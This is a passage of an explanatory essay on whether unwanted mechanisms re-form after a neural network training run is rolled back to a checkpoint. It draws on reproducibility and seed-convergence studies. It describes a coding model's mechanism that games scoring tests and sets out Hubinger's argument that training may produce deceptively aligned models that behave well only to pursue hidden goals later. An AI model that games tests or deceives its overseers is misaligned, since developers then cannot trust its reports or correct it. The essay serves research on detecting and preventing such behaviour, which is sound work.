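# Whether unwanted learned structure returns after a neural network training run is rolled back

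## What a rollback restores and what a second run can change

A neural network learns over thousands of small training steps, and the developers of large networks save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. In a *rollback*, they return to an earlier checkpoint, discard everything the network has learned since, and resume training from there. They usually do this for routine reasons, such as a hardware fault or numerical instability. A rollback could also be used to remove unwanted *structure*, where structure means a learned internal mechanism or a stable way of generalizing that someone can detect in the network. But the same training has already produced the structure once, so it may do so again.

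Suppose that at step 10,000 of a coding model's training, a monitor (any automatic test that the developers run on the network as it trains) reports a mechanism that recognizes the scoring tests and writes code to pass only those. The latest checkpoint on which the monitor finds nothing is from step 8,000. The developers can keep training and try to remove the mechanism later, abandon the run, or roll back to that checkpoint and pay for 2,000 steps again. Rolling back is worth the money only if the mechanism then stays away for as long as the developers need. How likely that is depends on what the checkpoint restores, what can differ in the second run, and what would count as the same mechanism returning.

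### What a checkpoint holds

A network is a function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights, which start at random values. At each step of training by gradient descent, the program takes a batch of examples from the data and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the objective. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning uses much the same loop, but the batch consists of the network's own attempts at tasks, and a reward for each attempt replaces the fit to examples.

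The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a shift. Common optimizers such as Adam store running averages of recent gradients for every weight. These averages, called the optimizer state, make each shift depend on earlier batches as well as the current one. A checkpoint that holds the weights without the optimizer state restores the network but does not fully restore the training process, because the first shifts after the rollback will differ from those in the original run.

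The *random seed* is the number that determines a training run's initial weights, the order of its data and any other random draws. After a rollback to step 8,000, a new seed can no longer change the initial weights, but it can change the order of the remaining data and, in reinforcement learning, the attempts that the network samples.

Restoring a run's place in the data requires more than the saved weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model built so that outsiders could check every training step, lists what the saved record must contain: the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the internal state of the random generator that mixes the sources, and the half-filled window of text left over at the moment of saving. *Deterministically restart dataloader after pausing training*, a guide from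 the chip maker Cerebras, describes rewinding to an earlier step, which works only if the system saved the data loader's state along with the weights at that step. Without that state, the network may train again on batches it has already seen.

### Three ways to train again

From the checkpoint the developers can do three different things, which casual talk of "running it again" tends to merge.

- An *exact replay* repeats the training with every input and every arithmetic operation identical.
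- A *re-run* keeps the data and the objective but lets chance details differ, such as the order of the batches or the rounding of sums.
- A *changed re-run* follows a deliberate alteration of the data, the reward, the settings or the length of training.

An exact replay must reproduce the structure. Write $S_t$ for the weights and optimizer state after step $t$, $B_t$ for the next batch and $R_t$ for the random draws that go with it. Training applies one function over and over:

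$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, B_t, R_t)$$

If $S_{8000}$, $B_{8000}$ and $R_{8000}$ are the same as before, and the machine carries out $F$ in the same way, then $S_{8001}$ is the same, and so on up to $S_{10000}$. The network at step 10,000 is therefore identical to the discarded one, including the mechanism. An exact rerun doesn't remove the mechanism, but it is useful for studying it, since the developers can save a checkpoint every ten steps and watch the mechanism form.

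### Why large runs seldom repeat exactly

Training programs store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision. Adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ and then subtracting $10^8$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^8$ from $10^8$ first and then adding $10^{-6}$ gives $10^{-6}$. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ leaves it unchanged.

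Every training step contains an enormous number of such sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) compute them in pieces. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, identify the order of addition as the main influence on whether two GPU programs agree bit for bit. That order can change because some programs add partial results in whatever order the processor's threads finish, because tuning software chooses among several implementations of an operation partly by timing them, and because the number of GPUs determines where a sum is split. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B-Base on two GPUs, repeated the run, and got the same result bit for bit. When they used four GPUs and kept everything else the same, some of the model's predicted words differed before training began, and the training loss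 then departed from that of the two-GPU run. In a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the more common 16-bit format.

Fixing the seed does not ensure that a second run will match the first. *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. The chipmaker AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* also treats repeatability from a fixed seed and bit-for-bit repeatability as separate goals.

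The number of GPUs can also change the data order. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on 16 GPUs, saved a checkpoint at step 150, and resumed from it on 8, 32 and 64 GPUs. With a standard loader, each resumed run received a different sequence of samples and had a different loss curve. With the paper's own data-loading tool, which kept the batches fixed, the curves overlapped. The paper also trained the model from scratch on each of the four GPU counts. Scores on one benchmark suite varied by up to 0.82 points with the standard loader and by 0.05 with the fixed batches. If the number of GPUs still altered the rounding in the fixed-batch runs, as one would expect, then data order caused most of the variation seen with the standard loader. The tool's developers made these measurements themselves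 on a small model, and average benchmark scores are weak evidence about any particular mechanism. Still, the results suggest that a re-run with reshuffled data may be quite a different experiment from one that differs only in rounding.

Exactly repeatable training runs may not stay rare for much longer. Qiang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, write that industry increasingly adopts bit-identical training as standard practice, and Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. The slowdown varies a great deal. Qiang and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order of addition in the backward pass of attention, a computationally heavy part of training, can cut that part's throughput by up to 37.9%. In a comparison compiled by Rhyner and colleagues, one system that repeats runs on an unchanged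 set-up loses 2% of its speed, while the OPEN-1B method, which gives identical bits on different makers' hardware, takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

The developers at step 10,000 can reproduce the original run exactly only if they switched determinism on before it began. If they did not, nobody recorded the order in which the original additions happened, and no later setting can recover it. Switching determinism on for a second run from step 8,000 would make that run repeatable, but it would not reproduce the run they discarded.

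So in practice most rollbacks lead to a re-run, whether or not anyone intended one. How much a difference in the last digit matters depends on when it occurs. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this effect shrinks quickly as training proceeds.

### What counts as the same structure

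If the second run reaches step 10,000 with different weights from the first, whether the mechanism has returned depends on how closely the two networks have to match. One could compare them on at least four levels.

The strictest test of whether a structure has returned is whether the second run produces the same weights. This will almost never happen outside an exact replay. It is also a poor test, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes.

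A looser standard requires the same components, meaning the same neurons or attention heads. Attention heads are the units in a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. A still looser standard requires the same function, meaning that some part of the network does the same job, wherever it sits. The last level is the same *out-of-distribution behaviour*, which is what the network does on kinds of input absent from its training data.

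For an unwanted structure, the levels that matter are function and behaviour. The developers object to the coding model's mechanism because it games the tests, whether it does so from layer 5 or layer 11. Components matter only indirectly, because a monitor that tracks the heads that carried the mechanism in the first run could miss it if it forms elsewhere in the second.

A role can pass from one component to another during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, perform the final step of copying the right name forward. In the smallest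 model they examined head by head, with 160 million weights, one head began performing this role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which supplies the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday), lost its role near the end of training, as a head six layers later showed more of the same behaviour. Performance on the tasks did not fall. For the name task, Tigges and colleagues also disabled groups of heads to measure how much each step of the algorithm contributed, and those contributions stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

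This happened within single runs, without any rollback, and on easy tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. But if the heads that implement an algorithm can change within one run while the algorithm persists, there is little reason to require that a second run rebuild the mechanism in the same heads for it to count as a return.

A component's appearance is also weak evidence of its function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared the attention patterns of groups of heads with the groups' measured contribution to the model's performance. In a model called OLMo, one group already contributed to performance at training step 1,000, before its characteristic pattern had appeared. In a Pythia model, a different group showed its pattern at step 512 but contributed nothing. A monitor that checked only for these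 patterns would have detected the first group too late and the second too early.

Models that share a function can also behave differently. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how language models pick up a labelling task from examples in the prompt. It finds the same algorithm in three models, but training determines which heads do each job and how strongly a gate suppresses the output. The gate has a large effect. On one type of prompt, Llama-3.2-3B emits a label 67% of the time and Qwen3-4B 10% of the time, through what the paper regards as the same fallback mechanism. These two models come from different companies and differ far more than two runs from one checkpoint would, but the example shows that finding a mechanism doesn't establish how often it acts. The reverse problem, where a mechanism is present but has no visible effect on ordinary training tasks because they never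 trigger it, is probably worse for the developers. A second run should therefore be tested both for the function and for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### The re-formation probability

The appearance, after a rollback, of structure that does the same thing as the discarded structure is *re-formation*. Because a re-run involves chance, the useful quantity is a frequency. The *re-formation probability* is the share of runs from a given checkpoint, under a given recipe, in which the structure forms by a stated step:

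$$p(c, R, T)$$

Here $c$ is the checkpoint, $R$ the recipe and $T$ the step by which one looks. The number is meaningful only if all three are specified. The checkpoint at step 8,000 may already contain an early form of the mechanism that is too weak for the monitor to detect, while a checkpoint from step 2,000 may not. The recipe includes the data, the objective, the settings and what varies between runs, because reshuffling the data may give a different frequency than changing the rounding.

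The training step is the easiest detail to forget when stating how likely a mechanism is to return. Suppose the developers did twenty re-runs and found the mechanism in eight of them by step 10,000 and in seventeen by step 12,000 (invented numbers). The return rate would be 40% or 85%, depending on the step. In reality they will probably have only one re-run or a few, enough for only a rough estimate of the probability.

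*Path dependence*, a broader notion, is the degree to which small differences in training change how the final network generalizes. When it is high, the order of the data or a chance event early in training can determine the outcome. It probably varies between training processes, and perhaps between structures within a single network, so asking whether neural networks in general are path-dependent makes little sense.

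High path dependence can help a developer who wants a different result the second time, but only if the paths divide after the checkpoint. A rollback keeps everything that the network learned before the checkpoint, including the effects of any early accident that may have tipped it towards the unwanted mechanism. Starting again with new random weights discards those effects. Most studies that vary the random seed use fresh starts, and so do many reproductions. For instance, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, trained an open language model again from scratch on a different kind of chip and matched the original on held-out metrics. Their result shows that a recipe can give the same average performance twice, but it is not direct evidence about what follows from a particular checkpoint, or about whether the two networks share their unwanted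 mechanisms.

A little arithmetic shows how far the two kinds of evidence can differ. Let $q$ be the share of fresh starts in which the structure forms by step $T$. Each fresh start passes through its own checkpoint at step 8,000, with its own re-formation probability $p$, and $q$ is the average of these. But the developers are not holding an average checkpoint. Theirs has already led to the structure once, and checkpoints with a high $p$ do that more often. If chance enters the re-run in the same way as it entered the original, the expected probability of a return is

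$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{q}$$

which is never less than $q$. Say the structure forms in half of all fresh starts. If every checkpoint at step 8,000 still has even odds, the chance of a return is one half. If the matter was already settled by then, with half the checkpoints certain to produce the structure and half certain not to, the chance is 1, and studies of fresh starts could not tell these two situations apart. Only runs branched from checkpoints can.

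Fresh starts are most informative when nearly all of them produce the structure, because training from almost any checkpoint will then produce it too. A low count is much less reassuring, because a structure that appears in one fresh start out of twenty could still return in every re-run from step 8,000 if whatever made that run unusual happened before that step.

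## The case that the structure will return

Training mostly builds structures that help the network meet its objective, and a rollback does not make them any less helpful. For the coding model, the argument that the test-gaming mechanism will return has three premises:

1. The mechanism lowers the training loss or earns reward.
2. Training from the checkpoint at step 8,000 reliably finds it.
3. A re-run alters neither of these facts.

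If all three are true, the mechanism returns.

The first premise is true of the coding model, since code that passes the scoring tests earns reward whether or not it does the job. It is less certain for by-products. A network may pick up a habit on unfamiliar inputs that never affected its training loss, in which case the objective doesn't favour that habit over another. Networks that fit the training data equally well can differ in such habits. The gain also depends on what else the network can do. If the network learns to solve the tasks properly in the second run before it finds the trick, gaming the tests adds little reward, and training pushes towards it only weakly.

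The discarded run is already some evidence for the second premise. Suppose the developers know nothing about how easily the mechanism forms from their checkpoint, and treat every re-formation probability $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. The average of $p$ is then 1/2 and its variance 1/12, so the formula for a checkpoint that has already led to the structure once gives

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1/12}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

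A rate of two in three is a good reason to expect the structure to return, but it is far too low to call its return reliable. A stronger claim would need support from more runs or from general knowledge of how training behaves.

The third premise is true almost by definition when the dataset is fixed. It is less certain in reinforcement learning, where the network's own attempts are the data. If the mechanism began with an attempt that exploited the tests by chance, a re-run that samples different attempts may have no exploit to reinforce for a while. But the exploit would still be rewarded, and a network that makes a great many attempts will probably find it eventually unless it is very hard to find.

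The argument is strongest for structures that bring a large gain on common inputs and have no easier substitute. Basic language skills and crude exploits that work on most of the tasks fit that description.

### Low path dependence

If path dependence is low, the second premise holds for a wide range of structures. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) describes low path dependence as a world in which similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. The outcome then depends on the data and on the training process's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

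His toy example is a classifier trained on shapes whose colour and outline always go together, so that it could sort them by either. Swapping the colours shows that the network always sorts by colour. In the comments on the post, TurnTrout argued that the data explains a similar result with photographs. Image classifiers rely on texture, he said, because their training crops the pictures so tightly that no outline survives, and they learn shapes when the crops are looser. evhub replied that data and inductive bias are both essential. The dispute hardly matters for an unchanged re-run, which keeps both the same, but it matters more if the re-run is changed, because data is much easier to change than inductive bias.

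The evidence he gives for low path dependence includes *grokking*, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. A network learning arithmetic may do badly on new problems for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what it did in the meantime. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent arrives at a given solution with how often that solution appears among networks with random weights that happen to perform well. The frequencies were similar, which suggests that the particular route gradient descent takes has little effect on the solution it reaches. Grokking may be a poor guide to training in general, however, because a coding task has many solutions that are good enough, whereas arithmetic has one exact answer.

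The effects of early training could fade in at least two ways. A mechanism that forms late and handles more cases might replace the earlier one. Or a network with very many weights might have so many paths of decreasing loss between solutions that it seldom gets stuck in a worse one. In either case, two runs that look quite different at step 8,000 could still end up alike.

Under high path dependence, the mechanisms a network already has determine which ones can form next. evhub's evidence for this includes copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement-learning setups that sometimes learn the task and sometimes learn almost nothing. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, though he treated high and low as ends of a continuum.

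### Deceptive alignment under both pictures

He drew this distinction to estimate how likely training is to produce *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can later pursue a goal of its own. A developer would badly want to remove this structure by a rollback but would have trouble noticing it, because the model behaves in training just as a well-meaning one would.

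The argument assumes training so demanding that a model must fully understand what the developers want to do well. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' goal built in. A *corrigibly aligned* model aims at whatever the developers want and works out what that is. A *deceptively aligned* model also works out what the developers want, but acts on it only as a means to a different goal.

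Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on which of these models lies at the end of the shortest and steepest path. The path starts from a half-trained model that pursues proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the real goal. For example, the model might head for the right-hand edge of a game level because the coin has always been there. To make it internally aligned, training would have to perfect the proxies before the model learns that it is in training. That order is unlikely because refining a proxy improves performance less and less, while learning about the world still helps. To make it corrigibly aligned, training would have to give it an accurate pointer to the developers' wishes. Any slightly wrong pointer, such as one to whatever the head of the company says, lowers performance until training corrects it.

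Deceptive alignment takes a single change: the model's proxies become long-term goals. A model with the long-term goal of getting coins, and an understanding of training, can infer that it should do what the developers want for now. Its performance improves at once. After that, the content of its goal no longer affects performance, so training does not push the goal to change.

Under low path dependence the route drops out, and evhub compares finished models by how much information it takes to specify them. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world $W$, its method of planning $P$ and its goal $G$. With $K$ for the length of a description,

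$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(W) + K(P) + K(G)$$

All three kinds of model need roughly the same $W$ and $P$, so the comparison depends on $G$. An internally aligned model has to store all of a complicated goal, and a corrigibly aligned model has to store an accurate pointer to it. Any simple long-term goal is enough for a deceptive model, and there are many such goals.

Deception does take extra computation, since the model has to reason from its own goal to good behaviour. This would make deception less likely if training favoured fast solutions, but he doubts that developers could make it do so without hurting performance. Among the translation models he cites, those just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

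He concluded that training leads to deception by default in both worlds. Asked for numbers, he put the probability of deception at about 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments and 70% for GPT-style language modelling, if developers kept scaling each up indefinitely. He told readers not to take the figures too seriously.

The most detailed objections came from commenter Robert Kirk. He doubted that turning proxies into long-term goals is a small change. The model must first be able to plan over the long term, he argued, and some proxies make sense only near the end of a task. He also questioned whether a model would know much more about the developers' wishes than its own goals reflect. In his view, it would learn about those wishes mainly because they are useful to aim at, so its goals should improve along with its knowledge.

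Kirk's reply to the simplicity argument seems the strongest. A deceptive model also has to represent the training objective in full, somewhere in its knowledge of the world. An aligned model could point to that same representation, and would then need a description hardly any longer than the deceptive one's. The argument therefore depends on how much description an accurate pointer needs, and nobody in the exchange had measured that. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called evhub's 60% estimate for an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment quite implausible, and put the total risk from misalignment this century at about 20%.

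### What each picture predicts for a rollback

If path dependence is low, the structure would return from any checkpoint, and even after a fresh start, so the developers at step 10,000 would only delay it by rewinding further. The monitor's clean result at step 8,000 would be weak evidence that a re-run from there would stay clean, because later training would override whatever set that checkpoint apart. The developers could keep the structure from returning only by changing something in the re-run.

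If path dependence is high, a re-run can end differently as long as the two runs diverge after step 8,000, but that doesn't make a different ending likely. In the story above, the steepest path from almost any half-trained model leads to deception, so a second run would also start out in that direction.

The deceptive model's goal might change between runs, because it depends on which proxies the model happened to learn early in training. A re-run from a late checkpoint would probably keep those proxies, while a fresh start could produce a model that deceives in pursuit of a different goal. The developers would still have a deceptive model, so the structure would have returned if it is defined by its function.

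The same analysis gives a reason to prefer a rollback to further training. If developers catch a model deceiving them and train it to stop, evhub expects it to become more cautious about when to misbehave, because extra caution is a smaller change than a new goal. He wants to prevent deception from forming, and a rollback gives developers another chance to do that if the checkpoint is clean.

### How alike separate runs turn out

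Nobody has tested these predictions about deceptive models by repeatedly rolling back training. But there is a good deal of evidence, some of it fairly old, about how far separate training runs converge on more ordinary skills.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with different initial weights and different batches. At various points in training, they recorded the share of networks that labelled each image correctly. For most images, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. If the networks had learned independently, most of these shares would have been near the average accuracy. As training continued, images went from being mislabelled by nearly all the networks to being labelled correctly by nearly all of them, in a consistent order.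 The same pattern appeared in 100 text classifiers, and it persisted across changes to the learning rate, the optimizer and the sample of training images.

The shared learning order depended on the data. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, leaving nothing to learn except the individual examples, different networks memorized the examples in different orders. Networks also agreed less on images that looked less like the training set, though still more than they would by chance. Developers who worry about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expect less agreement between networks than the main result suggests.

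More recent studies look inside language models. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a very small model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each of many tokens in context, they estimated how the model's overall loss and its prediction of that token change together as each head varies. They used the resulting 16 numbers per token to draw a map that places tokens close together if they involve the heads in similar ways. In all four seeds the map developed the same overall shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Every map also had a "spacing fin", a protruding cluster of space characters that follow other spaces, which suggests that the models learn to count spaces.

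The heads behind this common layout differed between seeds. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, were heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in the first seed, head 0 in the second, head 6 in the third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth. The fin's development also varied. A group of spacing tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of the four seeds. Wang and colleagues do not know why, and they examined only the first seed closely.

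Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, likewise found consistent timing but varying location across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, each tested at 154 checkpoints. They measured how well the model's representations of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", predicted people's judgements of how closely its two uses are related. Performance changed sharply at similar steps in every seed, and attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

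Rivière and Trott also disabled the relevant heads in the main release of the model and showed that performance suffered. They did not repeat this test for the nine seeds, so the evidence about heads in those runs comes only from attention patterns. The sample is also small, since a structure that forms in only 72% of fresh starts would still appear in all nine about one time in twenty.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions instead of mechanisms. They took five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and measured how far the seeds differed in the probabilities $p$ and $p'$ that they gave to each possible next token $s$:

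$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models predict exactly the same thing. Agreement between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
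| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Induction heads forming |

The models' loss kept falling even while they grew less alike. In the last phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, models trained from different seeds ended further apart than they were at initialization. If reconvergence keeps strengthening with size, today's far larger models should agree much more than these did, but the largest model studied had only 410 million weights, which is small for extrapolating that far. Models trained from different seeds may also agree least on mechanisms that act only on rare inputs, even if they agree well on average.

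Attention in Rivière and Trott's seeds changed most during the phase in which Fehlauer and colleagues saw predictions diverge. So the small Pythia models were acquiring the same function at about the same time as their next-token predictions were growing further apart. Growing divergence between two runs therefore doesn't indicate that a particular function will fail to return.

### Looking for a better solution at the same loss

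All of those studies compare fresh starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a rollback because they trained the same finished model repeatedly and changed only the settings. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which control the size of the weight changes at each stage. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others cycled it up and down. They hoped one schedule would produce a model that fitted the financial data just as well but gave fewer harmful answers on other subjects.

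To find such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. Another language model assigned these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was 16 to 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but it fell to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness. Because the gap shrank as the number of questions grew, it was probably mostly noise. On the 320 questions, lower training loss generally went with worse alignment, with a correlation of 0.84.

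This result also shows that the first premise is stricter than necessary. Nothing in the financial data rewards bad answers about other subjects, yet no schedule clearly avoided them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found training reaches the broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one. An unrewarded structure can evidently keep returning if it comes with the easiest way to earn the reward.

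The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and it used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The loss curves ended close together, so the different schedules may not have made the runs different enough to find anything new. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the runs all reached one solution or several that share the problem.

Training runs can converge strongly in their broad development and still differ in particular structures. In Wang and colleagues' first seed, three directions account for 98.4% of the variation in how the heads respond to different tokens, but the spacing fin does not stand out in a plot of those three. The fin, though distinct enough to be named, therefore seems to depend on the remaining 1.6%. Two networks could match on almost every broad measure while only one of them contains a mechanism that acts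 on a few kinds of prompt.

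## The case that a second run may turn out differently

The argument for a return assumed that the unwanted structure helps the network meet its objective. Many structures do help, but some affect only what the network does on inputs that the training data doesn't contain. Suppose two settings of the weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, fit the training data equally well and treat some unfamiliar kind of input $x$ differently:

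$$L(w_A) = L(w_B), \qquad f_{w_A}(x) \neq f_{w_B}(x)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $f_w$ is the function the network computes with weights $w$. The gradient comes only from training examples, so it does not depend on how the network treats $x$, and the objective gives neither solution an advantage. The solution the network reaches therefore depends on inductive bias and on chance details such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A re-run changes some of those details, so it may reach the other solution.

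This can help the developers at step 10,000 only if inductive bias does not already heavily favour the unwanted solution and the outcome is not yet settled at step 8,000. There is good evidence that the first condition sometimes holds, but much weaker evidence for the second.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which the training data cannot settle which rule a network learns. The network reads a string of $n$ opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols. Two rules then fit the training data:

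- **Equal-Count** answers true if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nested** answers true if $o(n) = c(n)$ and, in addition, $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, like "(())", and the other half satisfy neither, like "()))", so either rule gives a perfect score in training. The string "))((" satisfies Equal-Count because it has two brackets of each type, but it violates Nested because its first symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept every such string out of training and tested the finished networks on 1,000 of them. They count a rejection as correct, so a network following Equal-Count scores 0% and one following Nested scores 100%.

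They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of *weight decay*, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. For each combination of settings, they paired each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. On the separating strings, the distribution of accuracy across networks had a peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. Sixty-six networks accepted every separating string, and only three rejected them all.

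| Layers | Behaviour on the separating strings (90 networks per row) |
|---|---|
| 1 | All 60 networks with weight decay learned Equal-Count. Of the 30 without it, 18 judged each string by its first symbol and the rest learned Equal-Count |
| 2 | Most leaned towards Nested, and 15 scored at least 90%. About 2% leaned towards Equal-Count |
| 3 | Results varied enormously. 20 scored below 10% and 13 scored at least 90% |

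If Equal-Count were the unwanted structure, it would almost certainly form in a one-layer network with weight decay, rarely form in a two-layer network, and form largely by chance in a three-layer one, all trained on the same data. So even when structures tie in training loss, inductive bias can still determine which one forms, and a change of one layer can reverse the outcome. Weight decay also made Nested more likely in two-layer networks and Equal-Count more likely in the others. LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% on the separating strings, and none of them learned Equal-Count.

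Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, with each network in one cluster or another. Their numbers look messier than that, since only 53% of the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended. The 18 first-symbol networks account for some of the remainder, but many networks apparently applied no clean rule.

The first-symbol networks show that monitoring only training performance can miss an unwanted habit. Accepting every string that starts with an opening bracket would get about half of the false training strings wrong, so these networks must have used a better rule on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the habit is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only where the training data penalized it. This fits the finding that one-layer networks that ended with Equal-Count often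 passed through a phase with the same score as the first-symbol networks. If they are right, rolling back to a checkpoint that already contains such a habit would restore it, and the training loss would not remove it afterwards.

Two other findings are more encouraging for a re-run. Changing the data order moved the final score about as much as changing the initial weights did, and changing either one alone moved it by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case. Of the two, a re-run can change only the data order. Networks that learned Nested also tended to settle on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so a network with a perfect training score at a checkpoint may not yet have settled on a rule. But Li and colleagues varied the data order from the first step and did not branch any runs from a checkpoint partway through training.

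The difference between the rules is often visible inside the network, even on familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head distinguishes positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from positions where they don't. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the separating strings, although about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head. A monitor could therefore use these heads to predict behaviour it had never observed. But the heads don't necessarily carry out the rule. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in networks with the more common type of head, so that it no longer singled out any positions, the networks followed Nested more closely.

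### How strongly simplicity breaks a tie

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained another 100 networks on the original bracket data, using ten seeds and ten data orders, as a baseline for experiments with altered data. The networks again fell into two groups. Most were near Equal-Count, and the average score on the separating strings was 31%.

They also use a theory of how a tie between solutions might break. In Bayesian statistics, one can ask how much probability a dataset of $n$ examples gives to the weights around each solution. For two solutions with equal loss, the leading term of the theory gives the odds

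$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights near it. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler in the sense that its weights can vary more without raising the loss. In the theory, the simpler solution has an advantage that grows with the amount of data.

The preference can be very strong. Li and colleagues trained on 200,000 distinct strings, so a difference of just 1 between the two coefficients would give odds of roughly 200,000 to 1, and separate runs would almost never disagree. The bracket networks often disagree, so either the two rules are very nearly equal in complexity, or gradient descent does not choose solutions in the proportions the theory predicts. Wang and Murfet treat the link between the theory and gradient descent as a hypothesis with some support. The second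 explanation seems at least as likely as the first, since a near-exact tie in complexity would be quite a coincidence.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The bracket task is artificial, and its designers removed every example that could have distinguished between the rules. An older experiment found a similar spread on ordinary English. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

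The runs' accuracy on new MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. A model that relies on it will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on pairs of this type, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the runs.

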